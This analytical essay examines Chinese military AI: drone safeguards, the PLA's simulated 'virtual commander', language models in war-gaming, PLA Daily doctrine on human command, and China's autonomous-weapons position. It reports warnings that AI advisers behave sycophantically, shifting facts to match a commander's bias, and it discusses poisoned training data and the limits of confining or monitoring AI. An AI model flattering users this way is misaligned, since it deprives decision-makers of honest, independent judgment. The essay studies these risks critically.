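Mako's evidence is mostly the lack of public mention of safeguards, which is weak evidence if programs that have safeguards rarely mention them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a program has decision logs. If programs with logs disclose them 80 percent of the time, silence lowers that chance to 17 percent. If they disclose them only 10 percent of the time, silence lowers it only to 47 percent. The 10 percent rate seems closer to reality, because China keeps most of its military research secret and television filmmakers have little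 reason to dwell on a log file.

Chinese engineers know about these safeguards, which are easy to find in Chinese publications. Quan's team at Beihang published a supervisor, a kind of runtime monitor, that blocks forbidden mode changes in flight. CICC's testability standard requires logs that let engineers trace a request from module to module. Neither publication proves that Atlas has similar safeguards, and outsiders cannot confirm whether a particular weapon does.

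Mako concedes that Western systems are not always transparent or compliant either, but considers their review processes better established and more open to outside scrutiny. That is a fair point about institutions, but it doesn't show that a given American drone has better software than a given Chinese one. Judging the American side by features that companies are still developing is also generous to it.

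Mako also finds little public evidence that designers built functions such as an abort command into China's exported armed drones from the start. The absence of such functions would matter less in these drones, which Mako describes as mainly remotely piloted, because a pilot can usually prevent an attack by not firing. It would be far more serious in Atlas if its drones can attack without an order.

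The criticism holds up best for buyers and victims rather than designers. A country that imports a Chinese drone can't rely on safeguards it can't check, whether or not they exist. To show that China sacrifices safeguards for speed, critics would need evidence of choices inside the programs, such as a monitor that engineers proposed and managers removed to meet a deadline.

### Robotic dogs on exercise

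The same questions apply to four-legged ground robots, which have already appeared with troops. Versions of the Go2, a commercial robot from the Chinese company Unitree, have carried rifles in PLA exercises, according to *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington. The PLA is also testing four-legged robots for scouting, clearing obstacles and carrying supplies. Chinese reports present them as networked packs that share data and keep working when individual robots fail.

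Singleton and colleagues say that current PLA writings call the intended split between humans and machines "human-set intent, machine-executed operations," but their memo's source for the phrase is a Chinese article about how foreign militaries use AI. The article is poor evidence that the PLA has adopted this rule for its own robots, though the PLA may well want to work this way. Under this division of labor, commanders would set goals and limits, and the machines would carry out the tasks and reassign units as the fight developed. As with setting limits before a swarm takes off, circumstances could change after the commander has decided.

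## An AI commander kept inside the laboratory

A person still sets the goal for Atlas and the robotic dogs. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defense University, in Shijiazhuang, gave that job to software too, though only in computer war games. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) describes a "virtual commander" that takes the senior officer's place in a simulated joint campaign, in which several branches of the armed forces fight together.

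The paper appeared in print in February 2025, but the South China Morning Post had covered it in 2024, probably from an early online version. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reported that the software had "supreme command authority" in the games and was "strictly confined" to the laboratory. The researchers built it because their war games had nobody who could play the general convincingly, though the headline suggests that the PLA had locked up a dangerous machine.

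### Why the team wanted it

The PLA uses simulations to test its plans for possible wars, including over Taiwan and in the South China Sea. When a plan goes wrong, somebody has to decide what the whole force does, and Jia and colleagues write that the command software in existing joint simulations can't do this intelligently. People can, but according to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a reworded repost of Chen's full article, the PLA has few senior commanders and they have little time for war games.

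Simulations need a lot of that time. Suppose planners want to estimate how often a plan succeeds, to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence. If the true success rate is p, they need about this many games:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

If a plan works half the time, estimating its success rate to within 5 percentage points takes 384 games. A general who played one game a day would need more than a year to test one plan and more than five years to compare five. The general would also get to know the scenario, so the later games would not test the same thing as the first.

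Jia and colleagues therefore want to make "man-not-in-loop" simulation practical. They would leave the human out of the loop to run more experiments, not to let a weapon operate without human control.

Software can start every game with the same knowledge, which makes comparisons between plans fairer. But Chen's article describes the virtual commander as learning from its victories and defeats. If it keeps learning while it tests five plans in turn, it will be more experienced when it tests the last plan than when it tested the first. Engineers would have to reset its memory before each plan or stop it from learning during the comparison.

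### How the software imitates a general

The design follows the theory of naturalistic decision-making, which psychologists developed by studying how experienced people, such as fire officers, make decisions under time pressure. These people rarely compare every option. They notice that a situation resembles one they know, recall what worked then, and do it again if it seems good enough. Jia and colleagues turned this theory into a model of the commander's thinking, a model of the commander's behavior, and a simulation model, which presumably lets the war game run the other two.

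According to Chen's article, the virtual commander relies more on experience than on pure analysis. It searches its memory for similar situations and quickly puts together a workable plan, even if it is not the best one.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an enemy has destroyed a bridge that carried the force's supplies. The software checks the most similar past case first and accepts any plan with at least a 70 percent chance of success.

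| Plan from a past case | Similarity to the present | Estimated chance of success | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bridge under air cover | 0.9 | 55% | Rejects it |
| Move the supplies by ferry | 0.8 | 72% | Accepts it |
| Take a longer road through the hills | 0.5 | 85% | Never considers it |

A program that compared all three plans would choose the road. Jia's team thinks missing it can be an advantage, because a real general in a hurry might miss it too, and planners need to know how their plan would fare under one who did.

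The team also gave the commander a personality, which researchers can adjust. Initially, it is an experienced and brilliant strategist who stays calm, never decides on impulse and quickly remembers similar cases. A simple adjustment would be to change the threshold in the example. A bold commander who accepted a 50 percent chance would repair the bridge, while a cautious one who required 80 percent would keep searching and find the road.

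Chen illustrates differences in style with two generals from PLA history: Peng Dehuai, who took risks, and Lin Biao, who avoided them. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* presents this illustration as a feature of the software, with "various avatars" that imitate such commanders, but Chen's article doesn't support that.

The researchers limited the size of the commander's knowledge base to imitate human forgetfulness. When it is full, the software discards some of its contents. The effect depends on which cases it deletes first. If it deletes the ones it uses least, it will lose its records of rare disasters, which a human general might remember for life.

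Chen writes that the virtual commander mirrors a human one in every way, including flaws, but the flaws he describes are a limited memory and a willingness to settle for a decent plan. By default, the virtual commander doesn't panic, so a plan that needs a calm commander may look safer in these games than it is.

The idea is also older than the headline implies. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes work on an American military simulation with two planned models, one to assess the situation and choose a course of action, and another to bias those choices toward a particular leadership style. Chen's narrower claim, that nobody had publicly reported a higher role for AI in military research, is hard to reconcile with this earlier work.

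### What the team measured

Within the game, the virtual commander makes the main decisions for the entire operation and bears final responsibility for them. It identifies new threats, draws up plans and changes them when a battle goes badly. In their abstract, Jia and colleagues call the design a "feasible solution" but report no test results. Chen quotes the team as saying that the software is easy to use, efficient and suited to repeated experiments. These advantages concern the running of the games and don't show that the software decides as a general would.

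The team could test that by giving 50 situations to the software and to several real generals, then counting how often the software's choices match the generals'. Generals disagree, so the fair standard would be how often they agree with each other. If two generals make the same choice 60 percent of the time, software that matches them 60 percent of the time is a good imitation.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* reports that an earlier Chinese program, Prophet 1.0 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven games to one at the National Defense University's joint operations academy in September 2017. If the two sides were equally good, Prophet would do at least this well only 3.5 percent of the time, so it was probably the better player. But the result doesn't show that Prophet played like a human commander, and a program that no one could beat would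 be a poor substitute for one.

Skill at a game may not carry over to war either. In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out that war games are closer to reality than Go or StarCraft because the two sides face different problems, chance plays a realistic part and the decisions carry high risks. They still find that current methods have serious limits. Defense One (2025) reports similar doubts about War Skull, a PLA war-gaming system whose second version dates from 2020. The system can switch strategies to suit different opponents, but unpredictable behavior in complex scenarios makes its value in real combat uncertain.

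### Who confined the commander, and how

The words "cage" and "strictly confined" are Chen's; Jia and colleagues don't mention confinement in their abstract. Chen refers to the principle that "the Party commands the gun," under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilize the PLA. This rule governs who may command troops, and it would apply to the software inside or outside the laboratory. Chen doesn't describe a technical barrier, such as a separate network or limits on what the software can send out.

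Chen also writes that the team saw both potential and risk in military AI and offered a "viable" solution to a growing conundrum. In the paper's abstract, the problem being solved is the bottleneck in running simulations without people. Both passages probably refer to the same claim. If so, the newspaper's readers would wrongly think that Jia's team had found a safe way to keep a dangerous AI, rather than a way to run more war games.

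EurAsian Times attributes to the researchers the view that humans will remain in command, but in Chen's article that is the reporter's own remark. The view matches official doctrine, since the PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that AI can't replace commanders, as Lim (2026) writes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

The virtual commander is most likely confined to the laboratory because it is part of a war game and commands only simulated units. This limits what it can do, but the limit comes from the software's purpose, and there is no sign that the team added it out of fear.

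### What confinement can and can't prevent

Keeping the software in the laboratory prevents it from giving orders to real ships unless somebody connects the simulation to a command network. Physically separating the two would be safer than a rule against connecting them, because a rule works only as long as everyone follows it.

That gap is harder to maintain when a war game includes real equipment. Zhang, Li and Mao (2026), in *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战*, visited a Rocket Force brigade for the PLA's newspaper and watched it train against an AI opponent, the "smart blue force." When an unidentified aircraft approached on the screen, a human officer in the training center gave orders, and real jamming and air-defense teams at a distant position deployed their equipment. If the brigade replaced that officer with a virtual commander, its orders would reach real soldiers outside the laboratory.

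Confining the software to the laboratory does much less to keep its judgment out of real planning, because planners can still receive that judgment in a report. This is intended, since planners test a plan in simulation to decide whether to keep it.

Suppose plan A wins 64 percent of 1,000 games and plan B wins 55 percent of another 1,000. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the software also commands the enemy, and always responds wrongly to a feint that only plan A uses, the result is weak evidence of how the plans would do against a real enemy. More games wouldn't correct this, so the planners would do better to replay both plans against several different virtual commanders and, at least a few times, against people.

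Keeping the AI commander in the laboratory also doesn't stop officers who train against it from taking bad habits back to their units. If a trick usually beats the software, officers will practice it. Jia's memory limit could make this worse, because an opponent that has discarded its earlier defeats may lose to the same trick again, while a real enemy would have changed its tactics.

The Rocket Force brigade considers its new system much more realistic than the old simulations, which soldiers had felt were like playing a video game. One of the brigade's leaders told Zhang and colleagues that the opponent now seems to be right in front of them. The system also records which teams react slowly or coordinate badly, which instructors used to judge partly by impression. But the newspaper doesn't compare the simulated opponent with how any foreign force fights, and an opponent that feels real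 may still behave unlike the enemy it represents. A team could improve its measured reaction time by getting used to the blue force's usual attack.

### Language models in later war games

Chinese researchers have since brought large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into several parts of war-gaming. In *Design and Implementation of Scenario Generation Based on Large Language Model*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use one to write scenarios, which set out the forces and conditions at the start of a game. The researchers, from the Army Academy of Armored Forces, the Army Staff and two numbered PLA units, say that writing scenarios the usual way is slow and that the results are hard to reuse. Automation carries its own risk. If the model gives the enemy 12 missile launchers when the source document lists 21, every game that uses the scenario will start with the wrong number.

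Other teams use language models to choose moves. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), who include Dong Zhiming and Guo Qisheng from the "parallel battlefields" proposal, write that older war-game programs adapt badly, use simple strategies and cost a lot to build. They propose combining a language model with older methods such as behavior trees, which are fixed hierarchies of conditions and actions. This could also help with control, because engineers can read and check a behavior tree's rules and could have the tree reject any forbidden move the language model suggests. Yin, Zhao and others have also turned to language models, in Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Decision technology based on large language model for wargame*.

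*基于大模型技术的可视化作战实验系统构建* (2026), published in the same journal as Jia's paper, describes the design of a combat-experiment system that uses language models, image models and many interacting software agents to simulate fighting. The system is partly intended to reveal a force's emergent abilities.

There is still little evidence of reliability. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a planning system around DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The system draws up an overall plan, then evaluates the tasks and updates them as the battle changes. They report that the model plans and follows instructions well within this system. A model that does so could still have a serious problem in a long operation. If it carries out each instruction correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of completing 50 instructions without a mistake.

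The United States and Taiwan have similar projects. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the US Army's staff college used language models to play a higher headquarters in a large exercise. In Taiwan, a researcher at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) built a war-gaming assistant that runs offline on a local computer to keep military plans from leaking to a cloud service. Accounts of Jia's commander don't mention a technical barrier of this kind. The barrier wouldn't stop an officer from copying down a bad plan, however, and INDSR warns that language models sometimes invent false information.

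Some of the Chinese work is meant for real command posts rather than the laboratory. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the strengths and weaknesses of methods for recommending operational plans, including ones that learn from data. *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* (2026), in the same issue of the journal, presents a design for a language model that pulls together scattered data for commanders making decisions. Defense One describes a similar system, Aiwu LLM+, which plans tasks inside command information systems. It comes from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force.

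An officer who uses such a tool receives its advice during an operation, when there is no time to replay the plan against other opponents. Much depends on whether the officer questions that advice. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports a warning in the PLA's newspaper that a model may alter the facts to suit its user's biases.

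## What the PLA's newspaper says about commanders and AI advice

For years, writers in PLA Daily have told officers that AI may advise them but a person must decide. The newspaper is the official organ of the Central Military Commission and publishes nothing without the institution's approval, according to Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University. Its articles therefore show what the PLA will endorse in public, but not what individual officers believe.

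### Advising, supervising and executing

A 2018 article cited by Lim called the human the "leading factor" in war, however far AI advances. Other writers were less confident that people would keep that role. One, writing in PLA Daily in 2020, compared the AI arms race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side takes a risk it would rather avoid because it can't trust the other to hold back. No great power dares to fall behind, so countries may field systems that are neither robust nor predictable. The writer also warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategy. In a fully automated war, AI might choose targets so quickly that the other side would have little time to respond, and both sides would be more tempted to strike first.

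A year later, an article in PLA Daily (2021) argued that decisions based only on a commander's experience already looked "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). It estimated that a full cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones in Nagorno-Karabakh were finding and striking targets almost at once. These figures probably compare different kinds of attack.

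*The China AI and Autonomy Report* (Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter, 2022) describes two articles that show how much the doctrine leaves open about human control. In one, a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy argues that people will remain integral to unmanned operations, from developing the technology to planning and carrying out the mission. The other predicts that technology will push militaries toward human-on-the-loop command of autonomous weapons, with human-in-the-loop command as an intermediate stage. An officer supervising a swarm as large as Atlas from on the loop could keep the authority to stop every attack but lack the time to examine most of them.

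A 2023 PLA Daily article on drones that fly with crewed aircraft also calls for more autonomy. It describes unmanned vehicles as not yet intelligent enough for fast, violent combat. It says they should keep formation and avoid threats automatically, and carry out orders from the crewed aircraft "relatively autonomously."

According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps*, a December 31, 2024 article in the PLA's newspaper favors a model in which humans plan and AI executes, but also one in which machines analyze data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions. These arrangements differ because in the first, an officer may only plan the mission and the radar-hunting drone could choose when and what to hit, while in the second, an officer approves the strike. Singleton and colleagues attributed a similar division of labor to the PLA based on an article about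 foreign armies. The newspaper article is better evidence that the PLA itself wants such a division.

The basic message had not changed by December 2026. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* says algorithms are good at calculating quickly, recognizing patterns and processing huge amounts of information. It says people should still be the ones to understand complex situations, see the nature of a war, make value judgments and bear ultimate responsibility.

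### How much of the increase is left

Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published from January 2018 to June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify particular arguments. He counted an article as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop."

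The number of these articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper was also writing much more about AI, so the number would probably have risen even if its writers had put no more emphasis on the point.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
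| Share asserting that authority | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025. Growth in AI coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, and greater emphasis for the other 36.

The growth in articles that link AI to command accounts for even more of the increase. Lim says that these articles roughly tripled, which would have produced about 135 articles asserting the commander's authority without any change in emphasis. That leaves only about 18 additional articles unaccounted for, and since "roughly tripled" is imprecise, the real number could be close to zero.

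Small counts also fluctuate by chance. If the articles are independent, the 95 percent range for the change in share among all AI articles runs from a fall of 6 percent to a rise of 82 percent. Editors often commission several articles on the same theme, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The keyword search may also misclassify some articles. The 2022 piece that treats human-in-the-loop command as an intermediate stage could count as support for human authority because it uses the phrase, and so could an article about American rules. Lim did not classify the articles by hand, and he warns that the numbers show only how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways. Reading a random 50 of the 153 articles would give a fairly good estimate of how many argue for human authority.

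The count is good evidence that the message persisted through a long period of growing enthusiasm for AI, but weak evidence that the PLA became more worried about machines taking over command.

### Accuracy, responsibility and Party control

PLA Daily's writers give two main reasons for keeping a person in charge. The Party has a third reason, which the writers mention much less often.

The argument from accuracy is that people make better decisions than AI, at least for now. According to the New Year's Eve article, AI works within limits set by its algorithms, rarely does anything original, and can make errors that nobody can explain. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, from November 2026, adds that AI has hidden uncertainty at every step of command rather than removing it. For example, a map may show the radar truck as a sharp red dot when the software assigned it only 60 percent confidence. *辩证看待精确指挥*,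 from June 2026, likewise warns officers against pursuing "precise command" mechanically.

The argument from responsibility would hold even if the software were always right, because a machine can't answer for a decision. The New Year's Eve article adds that a machine can't reflect on one either. Jiang Bin, a defense ministry spokesman, similarly said in March 2026 that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes the ethics of war and responsibility for it. His remarks appear in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military Uses of AI Should Remain Human-Led and Prevent Loss of Control"). He was answering a question about American operations against Venezuela and Iran, so his statement was also criticism of a rival.

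Party control requires that force be used only on the orders of people the Party can direct and punish. In Lim's collection, operational arguments for human command outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. He cautions against reading too much into this ratio, because professional duty and loyalty to the Party are not separate in the PLA. A writer who defends the commander's authority may be defending the officer corps against political interference as well as algorithms.

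The three reasons have different consequences:

| Reason | Would better AI weaken it? | Does it allow junior officers to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, wherever AI judges better than people | Yes, if they know the situation best |
| Responsibility | No | Yes, since they can also answer for a decision |
| Party control | Yes, if leaders trust software more than officers | Only within limits the Party accepts |

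Suppose the drone's software identifies radar trucks correctly 99 percent of the time and an officer does so 95 percent of the time. On accuracy alone, the software should decide. An officer would still have to approve the strike so that someone is responsible for it, but this might prevent very few errors, because an officer could approve 96 attacks without checking any of them and still be responsible for them all.

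### Missing generals

Lim argues that Xi is undermining this doctrine by removing the people it depends on. On 24 January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin is the only one left of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022. He spent his career enforcing discipline and has never commanded troops in the field.

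Later reports largely support this account. The Politburo expelled both men from the Party and the military, and key posts were still vacant in September, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). Wright notes in *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026) that Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo in November. In August, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) that, at lower levels, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key leadership positions have permanent holders.

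The purges weaken only one of the three arguments for human command, which is that officers can make better decisions than software and notice its mistakes. Officers with less experience are less likely to do either. But an acting commander can take responsibility for a strike just as an experienced one can, and from Xi's point of view, the purges may have strengthened Party control.

China's long peace had also left the PLA short of experience well before the purges. In March 2025, ten months before the defense ministry announced the investigations, the Foreign Policy Research Institute argued that China was already using AI and war games as a substitute for combat experience. The purges may have increased the PLA's existing need for such a substitute.

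Lim goes further and suggests Xi hopes AI will compensate for commanders he doesn't trust. He builds on *China's AI Arsenal*, which drew a similar inference from purchasing records. The inference is plausible but hard to test, because an army that trusted its officers would also want software that finds targets faster. PLA Daily offers almost no support for replacing commanders with AI, and Lim takes this to mean the leadership is imposing AI on an institution that publicly rejects such a role for it.

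The leadership and the institution are hard to separate in this way. The newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so the same leadership approves the articles and oversees the purges. That leadership may sincerely want experienced commanders in charge and still consider disloyal ones a greater danger. The newspaper's writers also don't always defend experience, as the 2021 complaint about "dull and slow" decisions shows.

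### Poisoned data and false reports

Bad data could mislead even a very experienced commander. According to the 2020 article, algorithms built on large datasets are fragile when an enemy feeds them "toxic data" (有毒数据). *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), a review of more than 370 PLA Daily articles, lists biased data and manipulation by an adversary among the risks that the PLA acknowledges, along with malfunctions and ethical dilemmas.

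Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to the quality or management of data. The yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Some articles warn that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. Others describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in an evaluation but badly elsewhere.

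The PLA can also corrupt its own data. If officers are afraid to report bad news, a planning system that relies on their reports will produce estimates that are too optimistic. Suppose a plan needs at least six of ten missile batteries to work. Their commanders' reports suggest that each has a 90 percent chance of working, but the true figure is 60 percent. Software using the reported figure would calculate a 99.8 percent chance of having enough batteries, when the real chance is 63 percent. Collecting more reports from the same officers wouldn't correct the error.

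The risk is much lower for software that finds targets in images or tracks submarines because, as Lim points out, it learns mainly from sensors rather than from reports that people may slant to please their superiors. The risk is greatest for decision-support AI that uses records of readiness, supplies and personnel.

Lim found that the term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared in PLA Daily six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results," which may explain part of the increase. But none of the articles in his collection connects the fear created by the purges with the data that military AI would learn from. He searched for several combinations of terms and found only articles on civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical flaws.

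Officers may have noticed the problem and stayed silent because no one could blame the chairman's purges in a newspaper he controls. Lim acknowledges this but argues that the silence is still harmful, because the PLA can't openly debate or train against a danger that its writers can't name. But the PLA could work on the problem in classified studies, or improve the data without discussing why officers lie. For instance, inspectors could compare a battery's reported readiness with data from its maintenance sensors.

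Generative AI, which produces text or images, could introduce false information even when no report is deliberately false. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a handful of PLA Daily articles discuss its use in military intelligence and say it will produce intelligence reports, predict changes on the battlefield and support commanders' decisions. If a model invents a detail in an intelligence report, a second model may use that report as evidence, and the commander will then have two sources for the same false detail.

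### When the adviser agrees with the commander

In June 2026, an article in PLA Daily warned of "AI sycophancy," the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is plainly wrong. The article, which Liu describes, attributed this to training methods and human feedback. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

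Suppose a commander thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the radar truck is at the northern of two possible sites. He tells the software this and asks for its assessment, and its output also favors the northern site. The more often its output would have matched his view even if he was wrong, the less this result should reassure him.

| Assistant (invented figures) | Agrees when he is right | Agrees when he is wrong | Chance he is right after it agrees |
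|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Leans toward his view | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 70% |

An assistant that always agrees gives a commander no information, but he will feel 90 percent sure if he believes it is independent. If he asks three times and treats each answer as a new opinion, he will feel more than 99 percent sure, even though there is still a 30 percent chance that the truck is at the other site.

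The June article warns that models can create "information cocoons", distort assessments and ignore alternatives, which confirms a choice the user has already made. The newspaper's rule that a person must decide does not prevent this. The commander still makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it, but the mistake is his own, and the software has only removed a chance to correct it. The article predicts more tactical and strategic miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage as generative AI spreads through command, intelligence and war-gaming.

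Human staff can also just agree with their commander, and a subordinate who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to. If software did the same, the commander would lose one of the few independent opinions he has left.

The article calls for action to keep sycophancy from harming the PLA. A year earlier, *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examined sycophancy as a technical, organizational and operational problem for any military. The Asser Institute, where Kwik is a researcher, summarizes his remedy as better system design combined with better training for users.

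A staff could take simple measures, such as asking for the model's assessment before the commander gives his own, or leaving his opinion out of the question. Engineers could also give the model the same 100 intelligence files twice, once with a note that the commander favors the northern site and once with a note that he favors the southern one. Every answer that changes with the note is a sign of sycophancy. Engineers wouldn't need to know where the trucks really were, so the test would work even with the PLA's limited combat data.

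### Asking permission level by level

At least four PLA Daily articles between 30 July and November 2026 argued for giving frontline commanders more freedom to act without orders, according to DroneXL, which relies partly on the South China Morning Post. In October, another article in the newspaper, *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology often changes the way armies fight, against their commanders' will.

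The first article in the series called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations." Under it, a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to subordinates. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level." For example, if a radar truck moves every ten minutes and three levels of command each need four minutes to consider a strike, the truck will be gone before permission arrives. Shi and Zhao also noted that long-range weapons can easily hit large, fixed command posts, and that a unit with its own authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

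Writers in the PLA's newspaper propose that a unit's authority widen automatically under a sudden threat and narrow again when the situation settles. This could save a unit that has no time to ask for permission, but a person or a program must first decide that the threat is real. If software decides, a false alarm could give the unit permission to fire without a second opinion when it most needs one.

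In November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute described how Ukrainian units use Delta, a system for sharing battlefield information. They wrote that troops can strike without further approval if the target is inside their assigned area and they were given the authority beforehand. These conditions resemble the limits an officer might set for a swarm before launch. Unlike the swarm, a lieutenant with this authority can still see that the target is a bus and decide not to fire.

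According to DroneXL, American analysts doubt that the Party will let officers decide. In PLA units, a Party committee oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. The doubt is strongest for large operations, and Shi and Zhao themselves want to keep strategic and campaign decisions centralized. It applies less to a strike on one truck, because a committee could approve the area and the rules in advance without considering each target.

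Accuracy and responsibility both favor giving such authority to an officer rather than a drone, as long as the officer has time to use it, but Party control might not favor the officer. *军规先于算法* ("Military Rules Before Algorithms"), published in October, argues that new weapons have changed war only through organization, tactics and command. If military rules come from headquarters and the Party trusts software more than it trusts a lieutenant to follow them, it could delegate less to its officers and more to its drones.

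## China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon

Chinese diplomats tell other governments that weapons must stay under human control, much as PLA Daily tells Chinese officers that a person must decide. They do this mostly in meetings on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Some of China's wording would be demanding for engineers who took it literally, but hardly any army would want the weapon that China proposes to ban.

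### Stopping a weapon "at any time"

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks countries to keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI. The paper says that weapon systems must be under human control and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. The ministry also wants a human to bear final responsibility, operators to be trained, and people and machines to interact throughout a weapon's life. It warns against the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences.

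The ministry gives no figures, so an engineer can't tell how quickly a weapon has to stop or how often the stop function may fail. But suspension is the easiest of these principles to design for and test.

Suppose the radar-hunting drone attacks unless it receives an order to stop. If an enemy jams the link, the officer can no longer suspend the attack. Engineers could avoid this by having the control station send a permission message every second and making the drone suspend its attack when it misses several in a row. The drone would then stop if the officer withdrew permission or if the link failed.

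The designer has to choose how many missed messages the drone should tolerate. In the next table, which uses invented figures, the drone flies at 50 meters per second and has a 20 percent chance of losing each message, even without jamming.

| Missed messages before it holds fire | Longest delay after permission ends | Distance flown in that time | Unnecessary pauses in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
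| 3 | 3 s | 150 m | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 s | 200 m | 0.8 |
| 6 | 6 s | 300 m | 0.03 |

Tolerating more missed messages makes the drone more useful but slower to stop. Testers could measure both effects. Real message losses often come in bursts, which would cause more unnecessary pauses than the table shows.

However, an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming it, so a swarm such as Atlas could not use this design and still attack with "zero signal."

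### Five traits, all required

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which countries should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these traits:

- **Lethality.** It carries a payload that is sufficient to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
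- **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

According to the online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China used the same five traits in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. By 2022 it used them to define only the unacceptable kind, which left room to discuss rules for the others.

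The working paper suggests that countries negotiate a ban on weapons with all five traits, following the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Canada challenged this proposal in the CCW's group of governmental experts that July, because it worried that the emphasis on lethality could leave countries free to build non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that the traits belong together and nobody should single one out.

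A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four traits, which gives 16 combinations, and the ban covers only the one with all four. If a weapon must have every listed trait to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, even though China introduces the list with "include but not limited to," a phrase that normally broadens a rule.

### Three drones under the test

Three hypothetical armed drones attack any person or vehicle they find, without anyone approving their targets. Drone A learns during flight but has a stop command. Drone B has no stop command, but its software never changes after launch. Drone C learns during flight and has no stop command.

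| Trait | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the ban cover it? | No | No | Yes |

Drone A's autonomy is open to dispute because a person who can stop a weapon has some control over it. The stop command may therefore remove two traits at once. China also doesn't specify how well the command has to work, so a manufacturer could argue that a command that fails under jamming is enough to avoid the ban.

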